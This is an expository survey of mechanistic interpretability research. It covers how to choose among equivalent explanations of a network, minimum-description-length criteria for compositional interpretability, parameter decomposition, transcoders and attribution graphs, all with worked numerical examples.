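People who want to understand what the network is really doing may want stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. They also suggest testing each explanation against several complementary criteria. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, and ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

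The pragmatic answer is reasonable for a fixed network and a known range of inputs. If two rival explanations both have perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each correctly predicts the result of every swap it describes. The choice between them matters more when the network receives unfamiliar inputs or someone trains it further. Two algorithms for XOR must agree on the four pairs of bits, but they may disagree on an input of 0.5. Networks that follow different algorithms may also change differently under further training.

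### Errors that resampling does not reveal

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested causal scrubbing on artificial examples with known answers. Causal scrubbing checks a hypothesis by replacing the activations that should not matter if it is true. The method identified true hypotheses and could measure how wrong a false one was, but it also accepted some false hypotheses. Their main explanation is cancellation, in which the replacements improve the network's performance on some inputs and worsen it on others, leaving the average unchanged.

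Suppose a network receives two random bits, a and b. The correct answer is a, but the network is badly trained and returns b. A researcher proposes that the network ignores b, and tests this by replacing b with a new random bit.

| Input (a, b) | Accuracy before replacement | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 100% | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 0% | 50% |
| (1, 0) | 0% | 50% |
| (1, 1) | 100% | 50% |
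| Average | 50% | 50% |

The average does not change, so the test supports the claim that the network ignores b, although b is the only thing it uses. This is possible because the network performs badly, which leaves room for the replacement to improve its answers on some inputs. A researcher could avoid the mistake by comparing the network's answers before and after the replacement on each input, since they would agree only half the time. The replaceability axioms of Palumbo and colleagues require this kind of comparison, so the hypothesis would fail them.

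Palumbo and colleagues cite Scheurer and colleagues to support their objection to tests that compare only outputs. Comparing each input separately doesn't answer this objection. In causal scrubbing, the researcher uses the explanation only to decide which inputs have the same intermediate value and can therefore exchange activations. Suppose one explanation of the doubling machine gives the intermediate value as 2x and another as x³. Under both, two inputs share a value only if they are the same number, so the researcher would make exactly the same replacements and the two explanations must get the same score.

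Limits on the translation can separate these two. If the researcher restricts the abstraction map α to straight-line formulas, the cubing explanation fails. For inputs of 0, 1 and 2, the machine's intermediate values are 0, 2 and 4, while the explanation's are 0, 1 and 8. A straight line that maps 0 to 0 and 2 to 1 must map 4 to 2, not 8. The same limit on the concretisation map γ excludes the cubing explanation too, because translating back requires a cube root. However, "add a half, then double" and "double and add 1, then do nothing" still pass.

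### Which maps researchers should allow

The theorem revives an old dispute in the philosophy of mind. Geiger and colleagues recount how Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping counts, a physical system can trivially implement a computation. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations between the system's parts must also match those in the computation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies even with this stricter requirement.

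Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion in a limited sense. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and they are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any map. Even a contrived map gives the researcher a reliable way to control the network, because it specifies which change to the network changes one variable in the algorithm. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

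The task of comparing two pairs of objects illustrates the difference. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and the natural algorithm checks each pair separately. Another system could have one component that checks the first pair and a second that works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No component checks the second pair, yet a translation can recover that result, because the second pair matches exactly when the first component's result agrees with the final answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "no", the objects in the second pair must differ.

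Under this translation the system implements the natural algorithm. But to imitate setting the first comparison to "match", a researcher has to change one component's value and also rewire the other component so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would deny that the system ever represents whether the second pair matches.

An account of representation might help narrow the choice of alignment maps. Geiger and colleagues count part of a system as representing a property when the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can get the property wrong. A researcher could allow only maps that pick out parts meeting a standard like this. But an intermediate part usually gets its meaning from its causal role, which the alignment map determines. Narrowing the choice would therefore require a theory of representation that doesn't depend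 entirely on causal role. Geiger and colleagues mention this option but don't adopt it.

They put more weight on generalisation. Suppose a child compares one pair of shapes with one pair of faces, and we think the child follows the natural algorithm. We should then expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we would conclude that we had misdescribed the ability. Likewise, an alignment map that tracks how a network works should help predict its behaviour on inputs not used to find the map. Geiger and colleagues point to work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps did help predict behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price falls between two numbers might use Turkish lira instead of dollars.

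Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this approach. When they trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, interchange intervention accuracy on the recipient task was low, as it would be if the maps had mostly memorised what to do with particular names. But researchers have to choose the new inputs carefully, because the maps did generalise to unseen sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models.

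Testing whether an explanation generalises also cannot rule out simpler rivals. The translation y/2 + ½ works for every number, so no new input can distinguish "add a half, then double" from the machine's real steps.

### Treating equivalent explanations as one

One could instead accept that several descriptions fit a network and ask which of them really differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. By this definition, if straight-line maps are allowed, "double, then add 1" and "add a half, then double" are equivalent because they describe the same machines.

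The definition still depends on which maps are allowed. If any map were allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues would imply that all algorithms for a task are equivalent, at least for networks that meet its assumptions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* therefore ties each interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction, and reports that definitions of equivalence that don't specify a level have pathological results.

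Nobody can check every possible model, so the paper estimates equivalence between two models, without first working out what either of them does.

1. Make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the behaviour.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one model's internal representations into another's.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant or to the other model.
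4. Repeat this many times and let p be the share of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer.

The score, called congruity, is then

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0.8 if the variant is closer 60% of the time, and to 0 if it is always closer.

The test worked well when the right answer was known. The researchers devised six methods for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of the numbers from 1 to 10, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates. They built 100 transformers for each method, all with at least 96% accuracy. Models that used the same method had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, so the score also reflected how similar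 the methods were.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the recipient task, where earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, which the researchers could not explain.

If the method is reliable, someone could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one. However, it has two of the problems above. It measures similarity with linear transformations, so it may miss a match that only a non-linear map would reveal. It also requires knowing which components are irrelevant, which for the language models was taken from published circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that many different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and a different circuit would lead to different variants.

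### Splitting a product of matrices

Compositional interpretability has its own version of the problem. Suppose a network has two linear layers, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and no nonlinear function between them. It computes W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix A,

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂(A⁻¹A)W₁ = W₂W₁.

One can therefore replace the layers with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ without changing the output for any input.

For example, suppose the network's first layer computes the sum and difference of two inputs, p and q, and its second layer doubles the sum and adds the difference. The output is 2(p + q) + (p − q) = 3p + q. If A turns the sum and difference back into p and q, the restructured first layer passes the inputs through unchanged, and the second computes 3p + q directly.

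| Version | After the first layer, for p = 4 and q = 1 | Second layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 5 and 3 | 2 × sum + difference | 13 |
| Restructured network | 4 and 1 | 3p + q | 13 |

A could be almost any matrix of the right size, so for a hidden layer of 768 neurons, the researcher can choose 768² = 589,824 numbers almost freely.

Both versions can meet Gauderis and colleagues' standard with zero error. The restructured version is a refinement of the original, so their framework permits it, and its parts combine to give the same function. Interventions do not distinguish the versions either, because setting the original hidden values to h has the same effect as setting the restructured ones to Ah.

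A nonlinear function between the layers reduces this freedom. If the function replaces negative values with zero, and each version must consist of a matrix, this function and another matrix, then in general a researcher can only reorder the neurons or rescale them by positive amounts, such as by doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. But a refinement can also move the boundary between parts. If the second part includes the nonlinear function, a researcher can again use any invertible matrix A, applying it at the end of the first part and undoing it at the start of the second.

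The same freedom exists inside attention heads. In the basic design, a head multiplies activations by one matrix to get "queries" and by another to get "keys", then multiplies queries by keys to decide how much attention each token receives. Applying A to the queries and a matching inverse to the keys leaves every attention score unchanged, so an explanation of one number in a query depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Researchers can avoid this problem by explaining the product of the two matrices, which is the same for every A.

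A researcher could also rule out the alternatives by requiring explanations to use the network's original layers. The restructured account would then be wrong about both parts of the example, since the first layer computes a sum and a difference. But this requirement would remove the main advantage of refinement, which is the freedom to choose other parts. Gauderis and colleagues allow the restructuring and choose between versions by the length of the explanation.

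## Choosing the shortest faithful explanation

When several versions of a network compute the same function, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest explanation that is faithful enough.

### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, holds that the best model of some data is the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits. The sender describes the model first and then whatever the model gets wrong:

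L(data) = L(model) + L(data given the model).

Suppose the data are 1,000 bits that alternate between 0 and 1 except in ten places. Sending them as they are takes 1,000 bits. Describing the alternation might take 20 bits, and each exception takes about 10 more, because 10 bits can pick out one of 1,024 positions. The total is about 120 bits.

These lengths depend on a code, which is a rule for turning descriptions into bits. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes, at most 2ᵏ models can have a description of k bits or fewer, so a code that gives some models short descriptions must give others long ones. Choosing a code is equivalent to choosing prior probabilities. In an optimal code, a model with prior probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so a model with a prior probability of one eighth takes 3 bits. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) uses this link to search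 for equations.

### A limit on error instead of a sum

Gauderis and colleagues treat the network's function as the data and the explanation as the model. They set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it. The standard approach would instead minimise the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections.

Their reason is that a network, unlike ordinary data, contains no noise. With noisy data, the sum discourages a model from fitting the noise, since describing it takes extra bits. But researchers know every weight of a network exactly, so anything an explanation leaves out is something the network really does. How much to leave out depends on what the explanation is for.

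For example, suppose explanation A takes 100 bits and needs 300 bits of corrections, while explanation B takes 350 bits and needs 100. A has the smaller total, 400 bits against 450. But readers don't usually receive the corrections with the explanation. For a reader who can tolerate only 150 bits of error, A is too inaccurate to be useful, even though it is shorter.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the tolerance. In the sum, both terms are in bits, so their relative weight is already fixed. With a limit, an explanation that narrowly misses it is rejected even if it is a tenth the length of its closest alternative. Researchers could reduce this problem by reporting the shortest explanation at several tolerances.

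The constrained form predates compositional interpretability. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) defined the best sparse autoencoder as the one with the shortest description among those whose loss stays below a chosen tolerance.

### The cost of the parts and the cost of understanding them

The length of an explanation for a human reader depends on what the reader already knows and wants, and nobody has a general way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore minimise a different quantity, which they prove is an upper bound on that length.

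A wiring diagram D describes a model M using boxes (the parts) and wires, and a rule F gives each box its function. F(D) is then the function of the whole model. An interpretation consists of I_S, which assigns an explanation to each part of the diagram, and I_C, which translates functions into human terms. The two must agree, so that I_S(D) = I_C(F(D)).

Representation complexity is the cost of stating the wiring and then each part's function:

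L_rep(M) = L(D) + the sum of L(F(f)) over every box f.

Interpretation complexity, L_int(M, I_C), is the length of the description needed to translate the parts' functions into human terms. For the machine that doubles its input and then adds 1, the representation consists of the functions 2x and x + 1 and the statement that one box feeds another. The interpretation is a two-entry dictionary that translates these functions as "doubles" and "adds 1". Adding the representation and interpretation complexities gives the compositional description length, L(M, I_S).

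The theorem is that

L(I_S(D)) ≤ L(M, I_S),

where the left side is the shortest possible description of the explanation. The proof has three steps.

1. The two halves of the interpretation agree, so L(I_S(D)) = L(I_C(F(D))).
2. Anyone who has a translation rule and its input can work out the output. The output therefore needs no more bits than the rule and the input together: L(I_C(F(D))) ≤ L(F(D)) + L_int(M, I_C).
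3. Anyone who has the wiring and every part can assemble the whole, so L(F(D)) ≤ L_rep(M).

Substituting the third line into the second gives the theorem.

Steps 2 and 3 assume that the reader can do unlimited computation, so a description counts as short even if it takes a year to unpack. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor model of people, and in an extended abstract they suggest that what counts as interpretable may depend on the observer's computing capacity.

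If a researcher minimises the right-hand side by restructuring a model without changing its function, and keeps the same translation I_C, then F(D) is the same function as before and I_C gives the same explanation of it. The left-hand side therefore stays the same, and only the list of parts, wires and dictionary entries used to reach the explanation gets shorter. A person plausibly has to work through that list, so shortening it seems worthwhile, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

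### Compressive refinement and the parsimony criterion

A refinement is compressive if it doesn't increase representation complexity. It typically replaces a complicated box with several simpler ones. This makes the wiring more complex, so the refinement is worthwhile only when the complexity of the boxes falls by more than that of the wiring rises. Gauderis and colleagues compare this to the computer scientist Robert Kowalski's 1979 idea that a programmer can change how a program runs while keeping its logic fixed, though they aim for intelligibility rather than the speed Kowalski wanted.

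A compressive refinement can still produce parts that people find harder to understand. The parsimony criterion states when it improves matters overall:

decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity.

This is the condition L(M′, I_S′) ≤ L(M, I_S) with the terms rearranged, where M′ is the refined model. A refinement that saves 80 bits of representation but adds 100 bits to the dictionary fails the condition.

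### The animal-and-colour classifier

Gauderis and colleagues calculate representation complexity for one small example, a linear network that takes 64 input features and returns four scores, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire.

In the simplest version, the network is a single 4 × 64 matrix. In the entangled version, the first 32 features pass through a shared box with four outputs. The animal head takes input only from this box, while the colour head takes input from both the box and the other 32 features. In the separated version, the colour head takes no input from the shared box.

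| Version | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | 4 × 64 = 256 | 3 | 2,048 + 48 = 2,096 |
| Entangled | 4 × 32 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 36 = 208 | 10 | 1,664 + 160 = 1,824 |
| Separated | 4 × 32 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 32 = 200 | 9 | 1,600 + 144 = 1,744 |

The last step removes one wire and the eight weights that connected the shared box to the colour head, which saves 16 + 64 = 80 bits. It preserves the function only if those weights were zero or contributed almost nothing. Otherwise, the separated version is a different classifier with a shorter description. The first step relies on a similar assumption. A single matrix can use all 64 features for the animal scores, but the animal head receives only 32, so 2 × 32 = 64 weights in the matrix must have been zero already.

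Compression here makes visible an independence that the weights contained all along. It could not have created one.

The separated version isn't the shortest, either. The shared box now serves only the animal head, and because the network is linear, a researcher can multiply the two into one 2 × 32 matrix. That leaves 128 weights and seven boxes and wires, or 1,136 bits, but the network's intermediate step disappears. The same happens to the two-layer network that computes 3p + q through a sum and a difference. Its six weights take 48 bits, while a single layer with the weights 3 and 1 takes 16. When no nonlinear function stands between two steps, merging them always shortens the description under this code if the merged matrix has no more weights than the two it replaces.

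### How far the result depends on the code

The direction of the inequality depends on the specific constants, although Gauderis and colleagues say the constants matter less than the direction. If each box or wire takes w bits instead of 16, the totals are 2,048 + 3w bits for the single matrix, 1,664 + 10w for the entangled version and 1,600 + 9w for the separated one. The entangled version is shorter than the single matrix only when w is below about 55, and the separated version is shorter only when w is below about 75.

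| Version | w = 16 | w = 60 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | 2,096 | 2,228 | 2,348 |
| Entangled | 1,824 | 2,264 | 2,664 |
| Separated | 1,744 | 2,140 | 2,500 |
| Separated, animal path merged | 1,136 | 1,444 | 1,724 |

Sixteen bits is a reasonable price for a wire, but so is 60 if the description has to say what the wire carries.

How the code handles zeros matters even more. Suppose each weight starts with one bit that records whether it is zero, and each nonzero weight takes 8 more bits. In a network whose colour and animal scores are independent, 128 of the single matrix's 256 weights are zero, so it takes 256 + 1,024 + 48 = 1,328 bits. The separated version has 200 weights, and if none of them is zero it takes 200 + 1,600 + 144 = 1,944 bits, which is 616 more than the single matrix. Much of the saving that seemed to come from better wiring under the original code arose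 because that code had no shorter way to write a zero.

Gauderis and colleagues call representation complexity objective, in contrast to the subjective effort of interpretation. It is objective in the sense that two people using the same code will get the same number, but they may not agree on the code. A classic result in information theory is that the shortest descriptions under any two general-purpose codes differ in length by at most a fixed amount, however long the thing described. But in a small example, that amount can easily exceed the few hundred bits in dispute.

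The separated version is shorter than the entangled one for any choice of w, because it has fewer weights and fewer wires. In other comparisons, the choice of w matters less when the parts are large. If the classifier had ten times as many input features, the two thresholds would rise from about 55 and 75 bits to about 713 and 843, and few people would assign that many bits to a wire. The choice matters again when a researcher cuts a model into very small pieces. It would help if researchers fixed the code before comparing decompositions and then reported whether a few other codes would change which one is shortest.

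### When compression is guaranteed to help

Gauderis and colleagues give a condition under which every compressive refinement passes the parsimony criterion. The code must be comonotonic, meaning that if one model's description is at most as long as another's, that model is also no harder to relate to human terms. A compressive refinement shortens the description or leaves its length unchanged, so under such a code it cannot make the model harder to relate to human terms, and the criterion holds.

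The guarantee is correct but rests on a strong assumption. To know that a code is comonotonic, a researcher must already know how people would rank the models by difficulty, and representation complexity was meant to avoid asking them. Designing the code therefore still requires human judgement. A researcher can make an informed guess by giving shorter descriptions to models that are sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical, but if the guess is wrong, compressing an explanation may make it harder for people to follow.

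An ordinary code is almost certainly not comonotonic. At 8 bits per weight, the network that computes 3p + q through a sum and a difference has the same length as the restructured network that passes p and q straight through. A comonotonic code would give them equal lengths only if they were equally easy to interpret, and most people would probably find one easier. Gauderis and colleagues say that the code in their classifier example isn't comonotonic, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. They instead argue directly that cutting the colour head off from the animal pathway doesn't make anything harder to interpret. Their argument is convincing in this case, because two of the boxes stay the same and the third takes fewer inputs.

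They also say that none of their formal results assumes explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. For readers who doubt it, they suggest treating the code as a pragmatic hope instead of a belief, because if the hope is false, the code is only longer than necessary. However, readers may still not understand the description.

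### Whether a short decomposition exists and whether anyone can find it

Breaking boxes into smaller ones could make the diagram unmanageably large. Gauderis and colleagues answer this worry with compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be built from smaller functions that each depend on a few variables, and the number of these smaller functions grows only polynomially with the size of the input. They cite a result by Danhofer and colleagues that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, and that deep networks of polynomial size can approximate all such functions.

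A good example is parity, the task of reporting whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. For 20 bits, a table of all the answers has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. But combining the bits one at a time with a running result takes only 19 steps, each with a four-entry table, for a total of 76 entries.

A decomposition of manageable growth therefore exists, but the result doesn't provide a way to find it. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the smallest circuit that computes a given function, and searching through the possible refinements of a network is similarly difficult. Training doesn't solve this problem, because it finds weights that approximate the function without revealing the sparse decomposition.

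Knowing that a sparse decomposition exists is also less reassuring than it sounds. Every network already has one of a sort, because its calculation consists mostly of additions and multiplications that each take two numbers. A diagram with one box for each operation is accurate and grows only polynomially, but it is the full record of the calculation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi rejected as useless. Compositional sparsity rules out exponential growth in the wiring, but the diagram can still have billions of boxes.

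### Shortest descriptions of activations

Researchers had begun to use description length in practice before anyone proposed the compositional framework. Ayonrinde and colleagues asked how many bits a sender would need to transmit a layer's activations using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. If L₀ items are active out of a dictionary of D items, and each active value takes B bits, then

description length ≈ L₀ × (B + log₂ D).

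The log₂ D term is the number of bits needed to identify an active item. For an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 active items out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, the full description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance and the total leaves out the dictionary, which the sender has to transmit once. At 7 bits per number, the dictionary would take about 134 million bits, which the savings would offset after roughly 34,000 tokens.

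At the other extreme, the dictionary could have a separate item for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. That is still longer than the ordinary autoencoder's description, and the dictionary would be impossibly large.

Minimising the number of active items, as researchers usually do, can lead to a bad dictionary. Suppose two features each occur half the time, independently. A dictionary with one item for each feature averages one active item and uses 2 bits per input. A dictionary with separate items for "only the first", "only the second" and "both" averages only 0.75 active items but uses about 2.4 bits. If the two features always occur together, however, the "both" item alone describes them in 1 bit. Minimising description length therefore produces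 a combined item only when the combination is common enough for that item to shorten the description.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The densest ones learned small fragments, and the sparsest learned something close to whole digits. The one with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but the dataset is easy, and they used description length only to choose between trained autoencoders, not to train them. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, a forum post, recommends the same approach, but on the grounds that ordinary autoencoder explanations are not unique.

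### Splitting up the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applied the principle to a network's weights instead of its activations. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the full list of weights as a sum of components, each with a value for every weight. Training pushes the components towards three properties.

- They add up to the original weights.
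- Only a few are needed for any one input. The method estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps the most influential ones, and trains these to reproduce the network's answer by themselves.
- Each is simple, in that it involves few directions and few layers.

The new method was tested on toy networks with known mechanisms. One network compresses five features into two hidden dimensions and then recovers them, and each feature has its own column in a 2 × 5 matrix. Standard methods of factorising a matrix find no more parts than its rank, which here is two. The new method found all five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means exactly the same direction), although the components were about 11% too small. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 6% too small.

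Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. The method found a component for each function, but some components also included part of a second function. This happened more often when the researchers spread the neurons over two layers. Training was sensitive to its settings, especially in the smallest network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the approach requires. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the newer method builds components from rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes another. It learns to predict which matrices matter for an input instead of keeping a fixed number, and tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the matrices predicted not to matter.

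### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It kept the random removals and added a search for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

An imaginary decomposition illustrates why an explanation should still hold when the components that are unimportant for an input are switched on or off in any combination. It has one component for each training example, built to give the right answer on that example and switched off everywhere else. It reproduces every output using one component at a time, so it looks as short as possible, but it is only a lookup table. It fails the requirement because the components interfere with one another when the unimportant ones are switched on. The same requirement is supposed to let researchers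 combine explanations of separate inputs. If one set of components explains the first input and another explains the second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

The decomposition of the model's 24 weight matrices uses about 10,000 pieces. On average, 205 of them matter at any one position in a text, and the decomposition's accuracy depends on how many of the others stay on.

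| Pieces switched on | Prediction loss | Share of the original training needed to reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces fully, others by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows that the short descriptions match a model at a much earlier stage of training, even though the losses look close together. The worst-case results are poorer, with a KL-divergence from the original model of 0.83 when the search for damaging removals runs for 20 steps and 40.2 when it runs for 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit noise in circuits that are otherwise idle, but they have no settled view of how much robustness is enough.

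In one case study, the length of the shortest explanation depends heavily on the test of faithfulness. The model predicts a closing angle bracket after the text "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. An explanation with 14 pieces is enough to make this prediction when everything else is switched off, but those 14 fail completely under adversarial removals, where the explanation needs 158. Switching off everything else can also give misleading results about which pieces matter. Removing the relevant second-layer attention pieces from the original model lowers the probability to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-piece explanation lowers it to 0.021 under the adversarial test, but leaves it at about 1 when all the unimportant pieces are off, as though the second layer's attention made no difference.

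By the measure of Gauderis and colleagues, which counts the whole model once, the decomposition may also provide no compression at all. Each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on the matrix, so the pieces in use take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million for the original matrices. The decomposition does save on each input, where 205 pieces amount to between 1% and 3% of the weights, but this figure leaves out the auxiliary network that predicts which pieces matter.

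Bushnaq and colleagues want short descriptions of the computation a network performs on an input, and they regard a short description of the weights it uses as only a proxy. They chose rank-one pieces and a penalty on frequently used ones because these choices worked well enough, and they say nobody yet has a principled, general measure of how simple such a piece is. The representation complexity that Gauderis and colleagues define requires that measure for every box in the diagram.

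## How far existing mechanistic methods are compositional

Researchers who restructure a network can keep the new parts close to the original ones or abandon the originals. Gauderis and colleagues sort interpretability methods into five levels by this difference.

| Level | Example | What has to match the network | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Post-hoc | Saliency maps | Nothing inside it | Any difference between networks that compute the same function in different ways |
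| 1. Architectural | Attention heads | Everything, since the parts are the network's own | Mechanisms that cross several components or occupy only part of one |
| 2. Piecewise | Transcoders | Each component, within a tolerance | Regularities that span several components |
| 3. Global | Attribution graphs | Only the function of the whole, within a tolerance | Which original component does what, unless the researcher adds further assumptions |
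| 4. Intrinsic | Weight-sparse transformers | Nothing, since the researcher trains a new network | The workings of any existing network |

A higher level is not necessarily better. At level 0, the machine that doubles its input and then adds 1 has the same saliency map as the one that adds 0.5 and then doubles the result, because both outputs rise by 2 for each unit of input.

At level 1, the researcher changes nothing, so recombining the parts reproduces the network exactly. This is little evidence that the parts are good ones, because it would be true even if each head did ten unrelated jobs. At the other levels, researchers accept some error, or a different network, in the hope of finding better parts.

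The match at each level concerns the restructured network, before anyone has described its parts in words. Compositional faithfulness requires that a reader be able to rebuild each part from its explanation, and a label such as "Polish surnames" does not contain enough information to recover a part's weights. A method can therefore meet the requirement for level 2 without being compositionally faithful.

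### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide MLP trained to imitate one of a network's MLP layers while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. A sparse autoencoder can describe what enters or leaves an MLP, but not the computation in between. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on three language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

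For an input x, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and z lists how active each feature is. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ × (sum of the values in z).

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance between them.

Each feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that it adds to the output. The direct contribution of feature i to feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

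zᵢ × (output direction of i · input direction of j).

Feature i's contribution is its activation zᵢ multiplied by a second factor, and only zᵢ depends on the prompt. If the second factor is 0.5, the feature contributes 1.5 when zᵢ is 3 and 2 when zᵢ is 4. By contrast, the effect of one sparse autoencoder feature on another has to pass through the MLP's original neurons and varies with which of them are active, so a result for one prompt may not hold for another.

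Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could work out what a feature responds to without reading the text that activates it. For one feature in GPT-2, they traced the strongest contributions back to features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between academic citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

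To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the MLP layer with the transcoder and measured the increase in the model's next-token loss on 3.2 million tokens. At a similar sparsity, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders in all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. The comparison may favour transcoders, since the researchers tuned the learning rate for them and reused it for the autoencoders. They also describe transcoders as about as unfaithful to the model as autoencoders are, so transcoders could still miss much of what the model computes despite doing well in this comparison.

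A case study illustrates what can go wrong. GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and it relies heavily on one MLP layer to do so. When researchers replaced that layer with a transcoder, a handful of features recovered most of the original performance, while it took many more of the original neurons to do as well. But performance dropped sharply when they included the 24th feature, which raised the probability of every year about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model.

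These tests replaced one layer at a time and averaged the error over ordinary text, so they measure neither the worst-case error nor the error that builds up when transcoders replace every MLP. Level 2 is also limited when a model spreads one computation over several layers, because each transcoder can describe only its own layer's share. Better training would not remove this limitation.

Researchers still use this type of transcoder on newer models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies the Qwen-3 language models using one transcoder per layer, each with 163,840 features. According to the paper, transcoders that span several layers are generally sparser for the same error but take more computation to train and more memory to use.

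### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then used them to draw attribution graphs, each describing how the model produced one token on one prompt.

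1. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix its attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values from that run.
2. Replace the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder.
3. Add whatever correction each MLP output needs to make it exactly right. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes.
4. Connect each active feature, input token and error node to the later features and outputs it directly affects.
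5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the answer.

After the third step, the restructured model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The outputs would match even with a transcoder that always returned zero, because the error nodes would then supply the MLPs' entire output. The exact match is therefore no evidence for the explanation. The explanation's value depends on how much of the computation passes through features instead of error nodes.

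| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, 18-layer model | About 11.5%, with 88 active features per token |
| Reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7%, with 235 active features per token |
| Same top token as the 18-layer model, without corrections | 50% of test prompts |
| Completeness: share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes | 0.80 in one example graph |
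| Replacement: share of the influence on the answer that goes back to the prompt's tokens | 0.61 in the same graph |

The 50% figure covers only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes many easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

On the example prompt, separate transcoders for each layer scored almost as well on completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. One likely reason is that their paths are longer. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. As a rough illustration, 64% of the influence can be traced to the start if 80% is explained at each of two steps, but only 37% if 78% is explained at each of four steps.

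An error node has no inputs in the graph, so tracing stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-text request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

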